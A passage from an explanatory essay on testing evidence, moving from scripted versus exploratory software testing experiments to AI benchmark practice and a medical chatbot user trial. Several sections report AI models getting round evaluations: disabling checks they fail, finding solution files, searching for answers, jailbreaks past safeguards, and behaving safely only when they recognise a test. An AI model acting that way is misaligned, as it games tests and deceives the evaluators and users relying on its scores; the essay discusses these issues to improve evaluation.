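Many of the 2007 students complained that they had too little time, so Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit. The students worked on their own over several weeks and tested a smaller set of features. This time scripted testing found slightly more defects, 6.06 per student against 5.47 for exploratory testing. In each experiment, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the two approaches were equally good.

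The two experiments do not prove that scripted and exploratory testing are equally good. Itkonen and Mäntylä calculated that their comparison had a statistical power of 0.39, which means it would probably have missed a real difference of the size they observed. Still, each approach did better in one of the experiments, so a large difference in either direction seems unlikely under these conditions.

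The difference in time was much larger. Students spent an average of 14.12 hours writing test cases and 5.35 hours running them, but only 4.58 hours on exploratory testing. They found 1.49 defects per hour with exploratory testing and 0.33 with scripted testing. About 40% of the defects from exploratory testing were severe or critical, compared with 39% from scripted testing, and the spread of difficulty was also similar.

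False reports were again more common with scripts, at 2.90 per student against 1.84 with exploratory testing. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that testers with a script may report every mismatch with it without looking for the cause, so that one fault leads to several reports. They did not test this explanation. The order of work may also have affected the comparison, since 48 of the 51 students did the scripted testing first. By the time they explored, they may have known the program better or been tired of it.

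The students said they felt they had covered the features better with written test cases. When exploring, many found it hard to keep a log and to work out combinations of inputs on the spot, and some lost track of what to test next.

### Counting the time spent writing tests

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues got a very different result in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014). They recruited 46 students and 24 practitioners from companies in Europe and Asia, and assigned 35 people to each approach. Everyone had 90 minutes, which for the scripted testers included writing their test cases. The exploratory testers found 292 defects and the scripted testers found 62.

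| | 2007 experiment | Replication | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 practitioners |
| Hours per tester, exploratory | 1.5 | 4.58 | 1.5 |
| Hours per tester, scripted | 7 writing, 1.5 running | 14.12 writing, 5.35 running | 1.5 for both |
| Defects per tester, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per tester, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |

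The difference almost certainly arose mainly because time spent writing test cases counted towards the 90 minutes here but not in 2007. Afzal and colleagues reused one of the two feature sets from the 2007 experiment, so the results for that set can be compared directly. The 2007 students averaged 6.28 defects in it by exploring and 5.36 with scripts. The new exploratory testers found somewhat more than that, while the new scripted testers found only about a third as many as before.

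A rough calculation fits this explanation. If the scripted testers had divided their time as the 2007 students did, spending seven hours writing tests for every hour and a half running them, they would have had about 16 minutes to run tests. At the 2007 students' pace, they would have found about one defect each in that time, compared with the just under two they actually found.

Both ways of counting are legitimate, and the choice depends on whether a team already has a good set of test cases. If it does, it wants to know what it will find by running them, which is what the 2007 experiment measured. If it would have to write test cases for a single use, it should count the effort of writing them too.

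Afzal and colleagues also found that severe and critical defects made up 45% of those from exploratory testing and 26% of those from scripted testing. Defects that took two or more inputs to trigger made up 35% of those from exploratory testing and 21% of those from scripted testing. The time limit may explain these differences as well, because testers in a hurry probably write simple test cases first.

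Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The separate tables for students and practitioners list 27 and 24 defects found by scripted testing, a total of 51 rather than 62, and the 11 missing defects include both of the critical ones. The text instead gives 33 and 31, a total of 64. The paper also gives overall totals of 27 false reports for exploratory testing and 44 for scripted testing, but its separate figures for students and practitioners add up to 44 for each type of testing.

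The main result holds whichever scripted total is right, since exploratory testers found between 4.6 and 5.7 times as many defects. The difference in severity also stays in the same direction, although scripted testing found only 10 to 16 serious defects. The data on false reports are inconclusive, because the difference was not significant even on the overall totals and there was no difference on the other figures. The two Finnish experiments are better evidence that scripts lead to more false reports, but their students came from the same university course.

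### Bolton's criticism of the 2007 experiment

Bolton's most serious criticism of the 2007 experiment, in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, was that the researchers compared the two approaches' efficiency without counting the seven hours of preparation, which they did not mention until the eighth of ten pages. He was right that preparation should count. With it included, students found about 4.7 defects per hour by exploring and 0.75 with scripts. Itkonen and Mäntylä later re-analysed the 2007 data in this way and also found a large advantage for exploratory testing.

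Bolton also objected that 63 of the students had never tested software before. Novice jugglers, he wrote, would probably drop about as many balls as knives, which tells us little about juggling. The criticism was fair in 2007, but a later experiment by Afzal and colleagues partly addresses it. Its practitioners averaged four years of testing experience, and the gap between the approaches was large for them too. Twelve of them found 120 defects by exploring, while another twelve found at most 31 with scripts. However, these practitioners also had to write their test cases within the 90 minutes. These experiments have not yet shown how experienced testers perform with scripts they had time to prepare well.

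Bolton's complaint that the paper mentioned no training in exploratory testing is weaker now. Itkonen and Mäntylä report that students in both experiments received the same training, including a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing. But one lecture is not much preparation for a skill that Bolton considers demanding.

The researchers had not observed how students explored, but assumed they did so ad hoc. Bolton replied that they could have watched the students or asked them. Itkonen and his colleagues later watched 11 practitioners at work and identified 22 practices. Several resembled textbook techniques, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, but testers applied them on the spot. This supports Bolton's view that exploratory testing has methods that people can describe and teach.

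Bolton's broadest objection applies to all three experiments. They credited testers only for the number of defects they found, not for other work such as noticing a new risk or investigating one important failure thoroughly. A tester who spent an hour tracing the cause of a data loss would have scored badly, even though the customer might have valued that more than six reports of minor faults.

The results of the 2007 experiment favoured Bolton's own side, but he told a reader on DevelopSense that he could not honestly use them to support it, which makes his criticism more credible. The reader had complained that advocates of exploratory testing offered no data of their own. Bolton's answer to this was weaker, as he said he had not found a good study and relied on his own and his clients' experience. That experience has no comparison group, so a flawed experiment with 79 students is better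 evidence on the narrow question of how many defects people find.

### Defects that a technique cannot detect

*A controlled experiment to explore potentially undetectable defects for testing techniques* (2014) repeated an earlier experimental design with different materials. It examined equivalence partitioning, in which testers try examples from groups of similar inputs, and decision coverage, in which they make sure that every yes-or-no decision in the code goes both ways at least once. The experiment confirmed that each technique, even when applied correctly, leaves some types of defect that testers will find only by chance.

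An online shop that gives a discount on orders of 100 items or more illustrates both cases. A tester using equivalence partitioning might try one order of 50 items and one of 150. If the program fails only when someone orders exactly 128, both tests pass. If the programmer forgot to make the program reject negative quantities, a tester using decision coverage can exercise every decision in the code without ever entering a negative number, because the code has no check for one.

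More careful work with the same technique would not solve either problem. The tester needs another technique, or a reason to try something odd. This supports leaving some testing time unscripted, although exploratory testers are also limited to what they think of trying.

Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo (2017), in *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques*, compared code reading, tests based on the specification and tests based on the code. They found no significant difference between the techniques in defects detected per hour, but the program being tested had a significant effect. They advise engineers to understand the product before they start verifying it, which is close to the context-driven position.

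Earlier experiments conflict on whether the type of defect affects how well a technique works. It did in several that Gómez and colleagues reviewed, but Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a series of eight student experiments in which it did not. They also cite a 2004 review which concluded that combining testers finds more defects than combining techniques. A manager with money for a second round of testing might therefore find more defects by hiring a different tester than by asking the same tester to use a different technique.

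### Hybrid processes

Most testers can combine scripted and exploratory testing. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) describes five levels between fully scripted and "freestyle" testing, based on focus groups with practitioners. At the exploratory end, testers can use their skill to find critical defects that others miss, but they cover the requirements less well and the defects they find are harder to reproduce. Participants in one group decided they wanted both approaches.

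Shah, Gencel and colleagues (2014) tried to combine the two approaches systematically in *Towards a hybrid testing process unifying exploratory testing and scripted testing*. They collected the strengths and weaknesses of each approach from 21 studies and from interviews with experienced practitioners. They then matched the strengths of one to the weaknesses of the other and designed a hybrid process with the practitioners' help.

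*A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017) describes a method for dividing testing time between levels of exploration. Practitioners rate each level on qualities such as how well it uncovers unknown defects, and say how much each quality matters to them. In one case the method recommended fully scripted testing for 21% of the time, mostly because scripts help testers verify requirements and reproduce defects.

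The case for mixing scripted and exploratory testing is plausible, but it rests mainly on practitioners' opinions. Shah and colleagues left trials of their process to future work, and the 21% comes from ratings rather than counts of defects found. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest another combination, also as a hypothesis, in which testers explore first to remove most of the defects and then use more rigorous methods to find the rest.

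### From a text editor to AI

The experiments' numbers are hard to apply to most AI evaluation because the conditions differ. The testers could check jEdit's behaviour against a user's guide, whereas evaluators of a chatbot often have no such reference for an open-ended answer. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so one trial may not be enough to establish a failure.

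The version of jEdit used in the experiments had many defects. The features tested in the replication contained 48 known ones, half of them planted, and Itkonen and Mäntylä warn against applying their results to products with very few. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous failure in an AI system, however, may find nothing in most sessions. Afzal and colleagues' results therefore don't show that people who probe an AI system freely will find four or five times as many failures as a benchmark does.

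The experiments also didn't compare standardised tests with fitted ones. The scripted testers wrote their own test cases for the product they were testing, so their tests were already fitted to it. Nobody ran a standard set of tests that someone else had designed for many products. Nor did anyone use the results to decide which of two products was better, which is what people mostly want from a shared benchmark. The experiments therefore can't settle whether AI evaluation should be standardised.

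The experiments support some more modest conclusions. Anyone comparing two ways of evaluating an AI system should count preparation time as well as running time, because including it can change the result completely. Evaluators should not assume that a long list of written tests will reveal more than a skilled person exploring the system. They also have some reason to doubt that free exploration leads to careless reports, since scripted testing produced more false reports in both Finnish experiments.

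### When a shared test suite pays off

All three experiments measured a single use of the test cases, but a shared test suite is meant for reuse. Suppose a shared suite takes 200 hours to design and 2 hours per use, while a test fitted to one deployment takes 12 hours, including its design. For *n* uses, the shared suite takes 200 + 2*n* hours in total and the fitted tests take 12*n*. The totals are equal at 20 uses, and beyond that the shared suite takes less time.

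Reusing test cases does not always save time. In the replication, students spent 5.35 hours running their test cases and 4.58 hours on exploratory testing. If those times stayed the same, no amount of reuse would have made up for the 14 hours spent writing the test cases. Reusing an automated AI benchmark is more likely to save time because each run may need very little human work.

The figure of 20 also assumes that both kinds of test find equally useful faults. If the shared suite finds only a fraction *r* as many per use, the cost per useful fault is equal after 200 / (12*r* − 2) uses:

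| Useful faults per use, relative to a fitted test | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 75% | 29 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 25% | 200 |
| 17% or less | never |

If the two tests are equally useful but updating the shared suite takes 5 hours for each use, the break-even point rises from 20 uses to 40. The calculation also treats all faults as interchangeable. If the suite cannot detect some type of fault, using it more often will not help, and a deployment where that fault matters will also need a fitted test.

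Many organisations can use the same suite. If 50 hospitals each needed one test, a shared suite would take 300 hours in total and separate fitted tests would take 600. But a hospital that built the suite alone and used it once would spend 202 hours, instead of 12 on a fitted test. Unless the hospitals agree to share the work, or someone such as a regulator or research group pays for the design, each will probably write its own test or do without one.

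## Shared benchmarks for language models

Automated benchmarks are easy to reuse, but evaluators can run them badly or read too much into the results. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for technical staff who build, deploy or independently assess AI systems. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The guide is voluntary, and NIST's list of the centre's updates showed no final version in early December 2026.

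### From the aim to the report

CAISI divides a benchmark evaluation into three stages: defining the aim and choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software wants a language model to answer its customers' questions. It is considering two models and has found a public benchmark of 500 bookkeeping questions.

The staff first write down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. CAISI asks for both, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). Here, the staff want to measure how well two models answer bookkeeping questions so they can choose between them. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that INESIA, the French evaluation institute, also suggests asking which results would change the next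 step. If the company would buy the cheaper model whatever the scores, it can skip the test.

Next, the staff record whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or through a proxy. Exam-style questions are a proxy, because real customers leave out details, misname things and ask about the company's own menus. CAISI considers automated benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less useful for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve people working with the system. The company's chatbot handles tasks of both kinds.

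The staff then set the protocol for the test. They decide which questions to include, how to word the prompt, which tools the model may use, how long it may reason and how to score its answers. Longer reasoning usually raises both the score and the cost. CAISI considers the decision about internet access especially important because a model may find the benchmark's answers online.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to start with a small batch and read some of the transcripts before a full run. A score may be low only because the scoring code rejected "1,200.00" where the answer key had "1200".

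Finally, the staff calculate the uncertainty and claim no more than the test supports. If the better model answers 410 of the 500 questions correctly, its score is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85%. The company can report that range along with the settings, but it cannot conclude that the model will answer 82% of its customers' questions correctly.

Like ISO in 42119-2, CAISI mainly standardises the order of work and the content of the report. The evaluator still chooses the benchmark and the pass mark.

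### The International Network's guide

The International Network completed its own guide in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft and follows much the same steps, but is meant for outside evaluators who run benchmarks written by others. Unlike NIST's draft, it does not cover tests of AI agents. It also gives little guidance on interpreting results, which is part of NIST's third stage, but it gives more detail than the draft on capability elicitation.

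Evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to suit a model may fit them to the particular questions in the benchmark. The International Network therefore suggests splitting the benchmark into three parts: two to five questions for trying things out, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the other 20–30% for the final score. It describes tuning on the final questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

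On the bookkeeping benchmark, the staff might use 5 questions for initial trials, 370 for tuning and 125 for the final score. For a model that scores about 80%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points on 125 questions and 1.8 on all 500. Fitting the setup to the model therefore doubles the uncertainty, which an evaluator can avoid by accepting a standard setup. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for tuning.

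The guide also warns about variation that evaluators might not expect. The same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it, for instance because one host has compressed it to save money. A model's answers can also vary even at the setting that should make them most predictable.

The Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritise, and whether cut-down versions of expensive evaluations are good practice. Small buyers would probably want these questions answered more than any others.

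### A standard safety suite

The industry consortium MLCommons standardises much more in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, which fixes the hazards, prompts, marking and grades. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law, money and elections.

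MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. Testers enter the prompts and record the chatbot's answers. A group of specially tuned language models then classifies each answer by whether it violates the written guidelines, for example by stating that a dangerous activity is categorically safe. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on the percentage of answers classified as violations. Each system gets one grade overall and one for each hazard.

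MLCommons generally grades systems relative to how safely two existing ones performed. Buyers can easily understand this comparison, but it is a strange pass mark because a system can earn a good grade by beating others whose violation rates would be far too high for a service such as a helpline for teenagers.

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate covers only harmful content and single-turn conversations, in which a person enters one prompt and gets one answer. It therefore cannot catch a chatbot that refuses a request at first but gives way when the user persists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned grades of Good or Very Good under standard use, but every model did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

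MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, which is still a draft at version 0.5. It called its main suite version 1.1 in May 2025, but the suite's product page still described version 1.0 in June 2026. English and French versions of the suite were available by then, and Chinese and Hindi versions were in development.

### Accuracy on the questions and beyond them

A benchmark score can be used to estimate two quantities, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained. The two estimates are often about the same, but their uncertainty differs.

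Suppose two models each average 80% on 200 questions. The steady model always answers the same 160 correctly and always fails the other 40. The erratic model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time. Their standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Runs of the test | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
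| Accuracy on these 200 questions | 5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Accuracy on similar questions | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar questions | 5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The steady model would get the same score if it took the test again, but it might do better or worse on 200 new questions, depending on how many were of a kind it fails. Running the old test five times doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the evaluator needs more questions. For the erratic model, more runs help in estimating accuracy on both the old test and new questions.

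Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is well established in other fields. In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI system an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and relates them to the probability *p* of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A system with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 38% chance at difficulty 2. The analyst treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a wider range of difficulties, estimates how much those difficulties vary, and uses that estimate to predict how the system would do on questions outside the benchmark.

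Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the method's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but more precise. The added precision depends on further assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

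On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly on the questions asked but not on the wider set. A buyer choosing between two such models has little reason to prefer the higher scorer. The question writers' difficulty labels were also only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so people may be poor at guessing which cases a model will fail.

Even generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, so a buyer with a different mix of cases has to reweight the results or run further tests.

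### One test with two setups

None of these margins accounts for changes in the test setup, which can make a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard setup.

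Under the same conditions, Fable scored 79% and Astra scored 70.3%. Astra's 100% score came with an advantage that Fable did not have, so comparing it with Fable's 79% does not show which model does better under equal conditions.

The 100% shows that Astra can solve these tasks with a suitable setup. This kind of figure matters most to people who assess dangerous abilities. If a model could carry out a cyberattack only with a carefully adapted setup, a determined attacker might build one, so a low score on the standard setup would be falsely reassuring.

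A company choosing a model for its own work wants to know how each model performs with the setup it will use, so it may need neither figure. If its engineers can adapt the setup to whichever model it buys, it needs an adapted score for Fable as well. It should also ask whether the people who adapted Astra's setup tuned it on separate tasks. If they tuned it on the test tasks, some of the 29.7-point gain might not carry over to new ones.

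### How quickly a fixed test ages

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was at its most informative for only part of a year. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test could therefore hardly rank the models. In November, Fable reached 79% with the standard setup. By then Astra had the maximum score with its adapted setup, so no later model could do better under those conditions.

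Evaluators call a test saturated when it no longer separates the strongest models. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, listed GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations. NIST had published its analysis of GPQA-Diamond only eight months earlier.

Replacing old tests keeps a ranking informative but makes results harder to compare over time. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered Artificial Analysis' main index in fourth place. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the model lost that place about a week later, when Artificial Analysis updated the index. Readers who compared the two rankings without noticing the update might have thought that the model had become worse or that a rival had overtaken it.

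The International Network recommends numbering each version of a test so that readers can tell which version produced a score. Publishers could also run some of the same models on the old and new versions to measure how much the change affects scores.

Saturation matters less to buyers who only need a model that meets a minimum standard. If all the strongest models score about 98% on an old test, the test cannot help anyone choose between them, but a buyer still learns something useful when a cheap model scores 70%.

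### Leaked test items

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model can answer 60% of unseen questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500 questions in a test. It will score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%. The standard error is only about 2 points, so the 8-point gain looks like a real improvement.

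In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps the test data secret from model developers. Some participants provide an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Others submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and scores them all with the same metrics. NIST publishes the scores along with their uncertainty.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began with three tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. NIST gives August as the start of the evaluation period and eventually wants AITE to include hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. The results at launch were far too few to show how much leaked test data has inflated scores on public benchmarks.

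AITE also combines fitted content with a standard procedure. An organisation with an unusual problem can supply its own data and find out how capable models handle it, without running the evaluation itself. However, the results may not generalise well to other organisations' problems. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes or see whether they resemble their own cases. MLCommons strikes a reasonable compromise in its AILuminate benchmark by letting anyone study the 12,000 practice prompts while keeping the official ones private.

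Hiding the questions doesn't prevent every kind of cheating either. The International Network warns that models may search for answers online, disable checks they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment. It advises evaluators to cut off internet access unless the task needs it, isolate the environment, and scan transcripts for signs of cheating.

### What the questions leave out

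A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are kept secret. In a 2025 review, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. For the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a gap between two models could be due to chance.

To address weak construct validity, the International Network recommends that evaluators precisely define the ability they are testing, measure its components separately and explain how the tasks relate to real applications. It also recommends that they consider whether to automate the marking, because automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score.

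The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, encountered some of these problems when it assessed NIST's draft against a real case, its test of whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending houses to buyers. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and its co-signatories concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. Existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this sort of discrimination, so an evaluator could follow every later step correctly and still miss it.

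When NFHA staff checked the raw data by hand, they also found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. An average score could easily hide such errors, but the letter does not give their number, so it is hard to judge how much difference the manual checks made.

NFHA wants NIST to support public benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and other high-stakes fields. It does not propose that every estate agent or lender invent its own test. Many companies could share a housing benchmark, even though its content would fit only one sector. This seems sensible where the same harm can arise in many deployments and individual companies have little incentive to look for it.

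### Averages and reliability

The steady and erratic models from the earlier example both score 80%, but they would be very different to work with. A company could find out which kinds of question the steady model fails and send those questions to staff. The company could not do this with the erratic model, which would answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 33% of the time.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded requests, altered data formats and simulated technical faults. The AI agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when the researchers merely reworded a request.

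Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and developers have since released much stronger models.

Newer results suggest that consistency still varies a lot between models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models interpret scientific images, using 161 tasks run three times each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first because it answered 103 tasks (64%) correctly all three times. Other models solved a similar number of tasks at least once but were much less consistent.

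Publishers of shared benchmarks can solve part of this problem by requiring several runs and reporting how much the results vary. They can also standardise changes of wording. Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the answer options are moved or reworded.

The accuracy of the answer key also matters. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, almost all the agents proved better at predicting their own failures than they had seemed. Mistakes in a shared test affect everyone who relies on it, although having many users also makes the mistakes more likely to be found.

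How much each failure matters is harder to standardise. An average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted customer database as one failure each. Researchers at Princeton University want evaluators to report severity as well. They point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but too low for a system that acts alone. A benchmark's publisher can record the failures, but buyers have to decide which ones they can tolerate.

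### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if a prompt suggests that it is being evaluated. The International Network treats this as a problem of external validity, because real users' prompts are unlikely to contain such clues. The problem is especially serious for safety tests, because a model that refused dangerous requests only when it recognised a test could score very well and still be dangerous in use.

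Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they think they are in a test. The Network asks evaluators to report such remarks with the results and discuss how they might affect validity. Evaluators can use another language model to search for these remarks, as long as people check a sample of its findings. But a model may also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and the Network describes measuring this as an open area of research. Evaluators therefore cannot yet say with much confidence how much test recognition distorts benchmark scores.

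Models can probably recognise well-known benchmarks more easily than fitted tests, since benchmark questions tend to follow a uniform format and many people discuss them online. Evaluators can make a benchmark harder to recognise by copying the style, format and complexity of real requests, but the more closely they copy one application, the closer they come to a fitted test. They could also run a common benchmark and compare the model's behaviour on it with its behaviour in a sample of real conversations. If a chatbot refused nearly all dangerous requests in the benchmark but only half of similar ones from users, they should suspect that it had recognised the test or that the benchmark's prompts were unrealistic in some other way.

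### What only a shared test can do

Private tests cannot replace shared ones when a company or government wants to compare systems. NIST evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and comparing such a model with American ones requires giving them all the same tasks.

Shared tests are also needed to follow progress across the field. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is informative because models from different developers took the same test. A company that keeps changing its private test to match its product may learn more about that product, but its scores from March and November will not be comparable.

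Shared tests can also help people who intend to run a fitted one. The International Network advises evaluators to try a few questions first and check whether the results are broadly consistent with published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the evaluators made a setup mistake or that the hosting company is serving a weakened version of the model. A buyer who runs part of a shared benchmark first could discover that the copy is faulty before spending weeks on a fitted evaluation of it.

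## Medical AI: test scores and results in use

Medicine is a good field for checking whether benchmark scores predict results in use, because researchers have tested some of the same systems both ways. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading language models scored 84–90% on questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. They also cite a review of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

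### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

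The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ and could send as many messages as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Each group supplied 600 answers.

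The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the model users on the level of care and significantly better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. At those odds, if about a third of the model users' answers named a relevant condition, a little under half of the control group's did.

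For a patient, choosing the right level of care usually matters more than naming the condition, and the gap between models and users was smaller on that choice. The models were not very good at it even without users, and Llama 3's lead over its users was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that these three models did not help people, but it doesn't show that people ignored excellent advice about where to seek care.

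### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where they dropped out:

| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

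On average, the share fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the user's answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow replies. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

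Two users described the brain bleed in very similar terms, but GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to an emergency department. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the New York Times. The newspaper's article, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), printed the second user's message, which said that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly.

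The loss at the end came instead from users, who were barely better than chance at picking out the models' relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, while users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. The scoring rule may exaggerate this loss a little because it counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which gave shorter lists fewer chances.

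### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow, so a faster test that could predict their results would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users' answers for that scenario were right.

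The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations overall. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

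In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. A more realistic simulation might predict people's results better, but someone would have to check it against real people first.

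Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test with real users before deployment. Such a test can still be standardised, as their own trial was in most respects. Every group got the same scenarios, questions and scoring, and another team could repeat the trial with a new model. Payments to the 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, at £2.25 each, although the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more.

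The trial still differed from real use, because the participants were imagining their symptoms and had no reason to be frightened. It also used models from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but thought it was unclear whether people using them would do better.

### The Epic sepsis model

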